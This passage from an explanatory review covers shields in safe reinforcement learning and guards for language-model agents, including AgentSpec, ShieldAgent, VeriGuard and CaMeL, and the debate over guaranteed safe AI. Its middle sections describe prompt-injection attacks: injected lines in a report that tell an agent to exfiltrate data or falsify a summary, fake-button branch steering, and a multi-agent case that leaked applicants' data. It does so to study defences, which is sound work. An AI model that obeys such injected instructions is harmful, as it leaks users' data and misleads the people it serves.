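In a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, only one of the four shielded versions found the best path. It proposed three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones. The other three, which proposed one action or received penalties, settled on worse paths. The learner stored a separate value for each state and action, so a penalty for a blocked action should not, in the long run, change the values of the permitted ones. The worse paths may therefore be due to the short training, although the paper doesn't explain them.

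The shielded car in the driving task also learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one still crashed at the end of training. Part of the difference may come from the fact that the paper measures progress in episodes. Each crash ended an episode, so the unshielded car probably had less driving experience after the same number of episodes.

In the hot-water tank, the shielded and unshielded learners both found an optimal policy, but the shielded one needed far fewer episodes with both of the standard algorithms tested, Q-learning and SARSA. The tank's shield dictates the valve setting in only 12 of 198 situations, as calculated earlier. A restriction can therefore speed up learning considerably even if it removes few choices, provided the learner would otherwise make those choices often and lose a lot of reward by doing so.

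The shield had no effect on performance in the submarine game Seaquest. It enforced only two rules, one for when the submarine had to surface and one for when it was not allowed to. The learner still had to work out from images how to collect divers and avoid enemies.

Alshiekh and colleagues do not state how many runs each curve represents, so small differences between the curves may be due to chance. Pranger and Könighofer averaged five runs per setting when they compared ordinary PPO with a version masked by a shield in grid worlds with lava. The permitted risk determines how close the shield lets the agent get to the lava. They argue that an agent protected against the worst behaviour of its opponents can concentrate on the task, because it doesn't have to learn to avoid them by trial and error. A strict risk threshold can still lower the final reward if the best route passes close to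 the lava.

### Why the results differ

Some apparent conflicts between studies come from how finely they divide the actions. Krasowski and colleagues cite a study of adaptive cruise control by Brosowsky and colleagues (2021), in which masking converged slightly faster than projection. In another driving study, by Xiao Wang (2022), the learner trained with masking reached the goal less often than the one trained with projection. But the masked learner had only three actions, while the projected one could use any command in a continuous range.

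The best replacement action also varies. In an energy-management study by Ceusters and colleagues (2023), the backup policy's action worked better than a random safe action. In the quadrotor tests without a penalty, the backup action was better for continuous PPO, and the random action for the other two algorithms in the table. A backup policy repeats the same few actions, whereas random replacement makes the learner explore the whole safe set. Exploration helps if the backup policy is far from the best one, but random actions work poorly in tasks that need precise control.

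The effect of a safety restriction also depends on the task. A hovering quadrotor earns the most reward near its target, which is also far from danger, so the restriction mainly removes poor actions. In driving, higher speed can increase both the reward and the risk. This may be why the neural-network shield in *RECREG* cut the return by more than half in two of three driving tasks, although it also greatly reduced violations. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* also gives the example of a car driving to a destination, where reward and safety may not coincide.

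The learner can still find the best safe policy only if the restriction leaves that policy available. Even if it does, the convergence argument by Alshiekh and colleagues doesn't extend to most neural-network methods, so the evidence for these comes from experiments. Krasowski and colleagues call for more theoretical work on how corrections affect convergence to an optimal policy.

### Removing the shield after training

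Removing a shield also removes its guarantee. Carr and colleagues report that agents trained with a shield remained safe after its removal, and that phasing it out gradually preserved their better performance. However, safe behavior in a set of experiments does not prove that the agents will always behave safely.

If the shield is removed gradually, the agent can try some of the previously blocked actions and learn from the penalties. Suppose the shield at first lets through 1 per cent of the agent's unsafe choices. If the agent makes 200 unsafe choices during this phase, it carries out about two of them, which may teach it to avoid the rest. Such actions are acceptable in a simulator or where violations do little damage. Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield when it is too conservative, for example because the states it avoids are undesirable but not critical to safety.

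The correction rates in the quadrotor benchmark indicate how much a trained policy still relies on its filter. PPO with a list of actions, random replacement and a penalty needed almost no corrections in the final tests, so removing the filter would have changed little in those episodes. When the same algorithm recorded the executed actions instead, the filter changed 82 per cent of its choices, so the policy would have behaved very differently without it. These rates, even when they are zero, apply only to the states that came up in the tests.

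*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* points out that an agent may still take unsafe actions if it continues to explore after training. Fixing the policy stops this exploration but doesn't prove that the policy is safe. Carr and colleagues note that removing the shield and the state estimator may make formal verification easier, because the verifier only has to analyse the neural network. If verification succeeds, it gives the finished policy a new guarantee that doesn't depend on the shield.

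## Restricting what language-model agents can do

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads text and decides which software tools to call, for example to search a database, run code or send an email. The model only writes the call. Other software executes it and can block it, much as a shield can block a learner's action. Developers have a particular reason to want this restriction in prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email or web page, which the model may then follow as if they came from the user.

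### Text instead of valve settings

The water-tank shield chose between two valve settings in a game with 602 states. An agent that writes a 100-word email from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰⁰ messages to choose from. The effects of sending one depend on people, websites and other companies' software, and nobody has a compact, sound model of these.

Harm is also hard to define. An overflow is a level above 100 litres, but whether a message does harm depends on what it reveals and who reads it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of an agent that adjusts medication doses by itself, which a hospital may forbid and a research laboratory may allow. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the difficulty of specifying correct behaviour is fundamental, not just practical.

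Some requirements, such as "never call the delete tool", avoid both problems. Like the traffic-light rules, this one concerns only the system's own outputs, so software that handles every call can enforce it with certainty. The agent could still destroy a file in another way, such as by overwriting it.

### Guards that check each call

AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules that restrict what an agent can do. A rule consists of an event, a list of conditions and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the software asks the user to confirm. The software can also stop the agent, execute a preset action or ask a language model to reconsider.

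The system ensures that whenever a rule's event occurs and all its conditions are true, the rule's response comes before the agent continues. There is no proof that the conditions capture the harm. For example, one rule stops a robot from pouring liquid onto anything outside a list of objects that may get wet, but it doesn't protect an object that was wrongly included in the list.

In a benchmark of household robot tasks, an agent without rules carried out up to 79 per cent of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With human-written rules, it carried out none, and it completed 54.3 per cent of the harmless tasks, down from 58.6 per cent. The researchers wrote the rules for the kinds of hazard in the benchmark, so the result is weak evidence about hazards that nobody anticipated.

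Wang and colleagues also had a language model write the rules. For the household tasks, they report a recall of 71 per cent, so the rules missed about three hazards in ten. One generated rule banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant. For an agent that runs code, the generated rules caught 87 per cent of the risky programs. The rules missed some programs because they protected only the files named in the examples.

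*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to turn written policies, such as laws and company handbooks, into temporal-logic rules. Before each action, language models and other tools decide whether the statements in the relevant rules are true, for example whether the user has given consent. Software then formally checks which rules hold, given those answers.

The guard can allow an action even when that formal check finds a violation, because each rule has a learned weight. The guard computes the probabilities of taking and not taking the action, and allows it if the first exceeds the second by at least a margin ε. Suppose that deleting a customer's record breaks a rule of weight 2, which requires a manager's approval, while keeping it breaks a rule of weight 3, which requires deletion on request. If no other rule makes a difference, the two probabilities are proportional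 to e³ and e², or 73 and 27 per cent, so the guard allows the deletion for any margin up to 0.46. Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules may be wrong, and enforcing all of them strictly would block many harmless actions.

On the researchers' own benchmark, the guard classified about 91 per cent of cases correctly and raised a false alarm in 4.8 per cent of the safe ones. They also attached it to an agent that worked on websites. On GitLab, a site for software projects, the share of completed tasks that complied with the policies rose from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent, so about half still broke a policy. These percentages cover only completed tasks, so they don't show how many tasks the guard stopped the agent from completing.

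### A proved guard with unproved inputs

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, prove something about the guard's code. A language model turns a request, such as a ban on emails to addresses outside the company, into a Python function p that allows or denies an action. It also writes preconditions and postconditions for the function. A program verifier then proves the statement

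{C_pre} p {C_post},

which means that if the preconditions hold when p starts, the postconditions hold when it finishes. One postcondition might be that p returns "deny" whenever the list of recipients contains an outside address.

The proof doesn't show that the conditions express what the user meant, and Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to check this. Nor does it cover the function's inputs, which a language model extracts from the agent's text at run time. The instructions for writing these functions include an example in which an email is to go to one address and to a woman identified only by name. The sample answer gives an address for her that isn't in the text. If her real address is outside the company, the function can work exactly as proved and still approve a forbidden email.

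The table shows results from a benchmark of attacks on agents. With VeriGuard, no attack succeeded.

| Language model | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack with VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 61.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 76.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 70.1% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 99.8% | 85.1% |

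These results don't show that the proof made the agents safer. A simpler guard, which asked a language model whether each action complied, also stopped every attack, although agents completed fewer tasks with it (68.3 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4). When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the verifier.

The share of completed tasks also depends on what happens after the guard detects a violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the task at once stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. When the guard only reported which rule the agent had broken and let it make a new plan, the agent completed 62.1 per cent of tasks, but 11.9 per cent of attacks succeeded. When the guard also blocked the suspicious tool call, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 63.3 per cent of tasks.

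Dongol (2026) points out in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that a benchmark of known attacks can't show that a defence would stop every attack. He cites Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

### Fixing the program before reading the data

Plan-first designs settle the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads anything that an attacker could have written. The symbolic planners described earlier also choose actions in advance, but here a language model writes the plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how one such design, CaMeL, works:

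1. A privileged language model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores whatever the tools return in variables that the privileged model never sees.
3. If the program needs to have a text summarised or interpreted, it passes the text to a quarantined language model, which cannot call tools.
4. The interpreter records which data each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks a policy, for example one that forbids emailing private data to anyone not authorised to read it.

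The main property is control-flow integrity, meaning every tool call follows a program determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Outside data can determine which of the program's branches runs, but cannot add a branch. The second property is that each call complies with the policy, given where its inputs came from. Ordinary software enforces both properties, so they don't depend on a model recognising an attack. But a model writes the program, and there is no proof that it does what the user wanted.

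The enforcing software has weaknesses too. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), features of Python such as its exception handling make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

According to *SPA* (2026), the f-secure system generates its steps one at a time and keeps untrusted results away from the planner, but doesn't check the inputs of every tool call. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), attaches labels for trust and confidentiality to messages, tool inputs and results. Nobody can trace exactly which part of a text influenced a model's output, so as a precaution FIDES carries the labels over to the whole response.

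In evaluations on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-type tasks with injected instructions, CaMeL was much more secure than filtering tools or marking untrusted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the reduction in completed tasks comparatively modest. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents that asked for human approval only when a call failed the label check completed the same share of tasks as an agent without labels, which needed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many approvals.

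### The right recipient and the wrong report

Suppose a user asks a CaMeL agent to send Julie a summary of the sales report. The privileged model writes a program that reads the report, has the quarantined model summarise it, and sends the result to Julie.

An attacker has added a line to the report with instructions to forward it to an outside address. The line enters the program as part of a variable. The last step already has Julie as the recipient, and no later step could send anything elsewhere, so the attack fails however persuasive the line is.

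If the line is instead an instruction to state that sales have doubled, the quarantined model may follow it, and Julie then receives a false summary through a permitted call. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that tampered text can also carry sensitive data or new injections aimed at the user's colleagues. Even without an attacker, the model may misread a figure, or the report may be out of date. Control-flow integrity holds in all these cases.

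A data policy does little to stop a false summary. The interpreter tracks that the summary came from the report, but it can't check whether the summary is true. A policy against sending anything derived from untrusted text would block correct summaries as well as false ones.

The recipient is safe only because the user named her. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to the reviewer listed in the report, the program would read the name from the report, and the attacker could choose the recipient unless a policy limited the possible recipients.

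Attackers can exploit a program's branches in a similar way. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. An attacker can display a fake button that makes the agent take a dangerous branch of its program, which the paper calls branch steering. These programs needed about ten times as many tool calls and branches as those for AgentDojo, so an attacker has more branches to target.

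The protection can also fail when one agent passes its result to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents, each protected by CaMeL, the task of sending Julie a summary of job applicants' data. The first agent read the database, and the second wrote the summary and put it into an instruction for the third. The third agent treated the whole instruction as a trusted request, so an injection in the database became part of its program. The agent then emailed the data to an outside address as well as to Julie.

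The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their benchmark of multi-agent tasks, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and none with the separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was only modest with the strongest models.

### A proof that covers every injected call

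Dongol uses Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove a theorem about plan-first agents. The theorem compares the real agent with a hypothetical reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker can learn nothing about the user's data from it that they couldn't also learn from the reference agent.

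Suppose an agent is allowed to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an injected instruction makes it send the calendar, the agent is still relatively secure, since the attacker could have got the calendar through a genuine request. The agent is not relatively secure if the injection makes it add a password reset code, because the reference agent would never send the code.

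The theorem concerns a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. Every plan is then relatively secure, whatever text the model treats as an instruction. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call, and that neither secrets nor the monitor's responses affect when the model obeys. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

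With such a monitor, the agent in the example could not send Julie her summary, because it has to read the report first. The theorem doesn't measure this loss, since the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't send the summary either. Dongol notes that a monitor blocking every call is also relatively secure, so one has to check separately whether the agent can complete its tasks.

Alternatively, the user can approve the exact message before the agent sends it. This keeps the agent useful and is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages. An attacker who can also measure their timing may learn whether a secret is identical to the approved text.

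The theorem covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply when an injection makes an agent delete files without revealing anything. It also doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare them with.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The guarantees above cover an agent's calls and the flow of its data, but not their effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes guarantees about those effects. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the model. A shield has the same three parts on a much smaller scale.

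Proponents of safety guarantees argue that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical, so developers should have to demonstrate that systems above some level of risk or capability are safe. They also argue that research could plausibly make such guarantees feasible while keeping the systems competitive. Critics mostly dispute this second claim, which one can reject while still accepting the first.

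Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He argues that even with such rules, software could not obtain accurate enough data about initial conditions to prove strong guarantees in the real world.

But a sound model can be much simpler than reality, as the tank's limit on inflow shows. The objection is therefore strongest where no such limit is both true and useful. For example, if a system proposed new molecules, a model that included every effect they might have on a human body would probably forbid almost every molecule the system proposed. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes this kind of objection about biology. He says the verification proposals would require something like a thousand years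 of progress in microbiology, and notes that the function of much of our RNA is unknown.

An advocate replies in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, on the forum LessWrong, that engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable. He accepts that no algorithm can verify every possible program, but says nobody needs to do that. Another FAR.AI talk, *Provably Safe AI*, describes researchers who trained a neural network to add numbers, automatically extracted a Python program that does the same, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example, but concludes that the approach is not impossible and that the law should ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds.

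This reply works for software, because engineers design everything the proof covers and can state exactly what correct addition is. It doesn't address Dickson's point about the surroundings, which nobody designs. Another commenter on LessWrong, who strongly favours software that carries its own proofs, still calls the proposals that Dickson criticises "wildly unrealistic".

Better AI could make proofs much easier to find, and perhaps suggest models and specifications. But a proof shows only that the specification is met. People would still have to judge whether the specification rules out the harm they care about, as VeriGuard's users have to do for a single Python function.

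The largest public test of these ideas is the Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in business- and safety-critical domains. One part of the programme would build the mathematical tools, and another would develop the machine learning.

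In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple, who then led the programme, expected many of the required capabilities to arrive soon anyway, so a dedicated team had become much less valuable. ARIA did not cancel the phase because it had found the guarantees unattainable.

Ammann has since become director. In 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page described an expansion of the work on mathematical tools and a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is also funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in use, including software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. These proofs cover programs and circuits, so even complete success would leave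 open whether anyone can build adequate models of biology or society.
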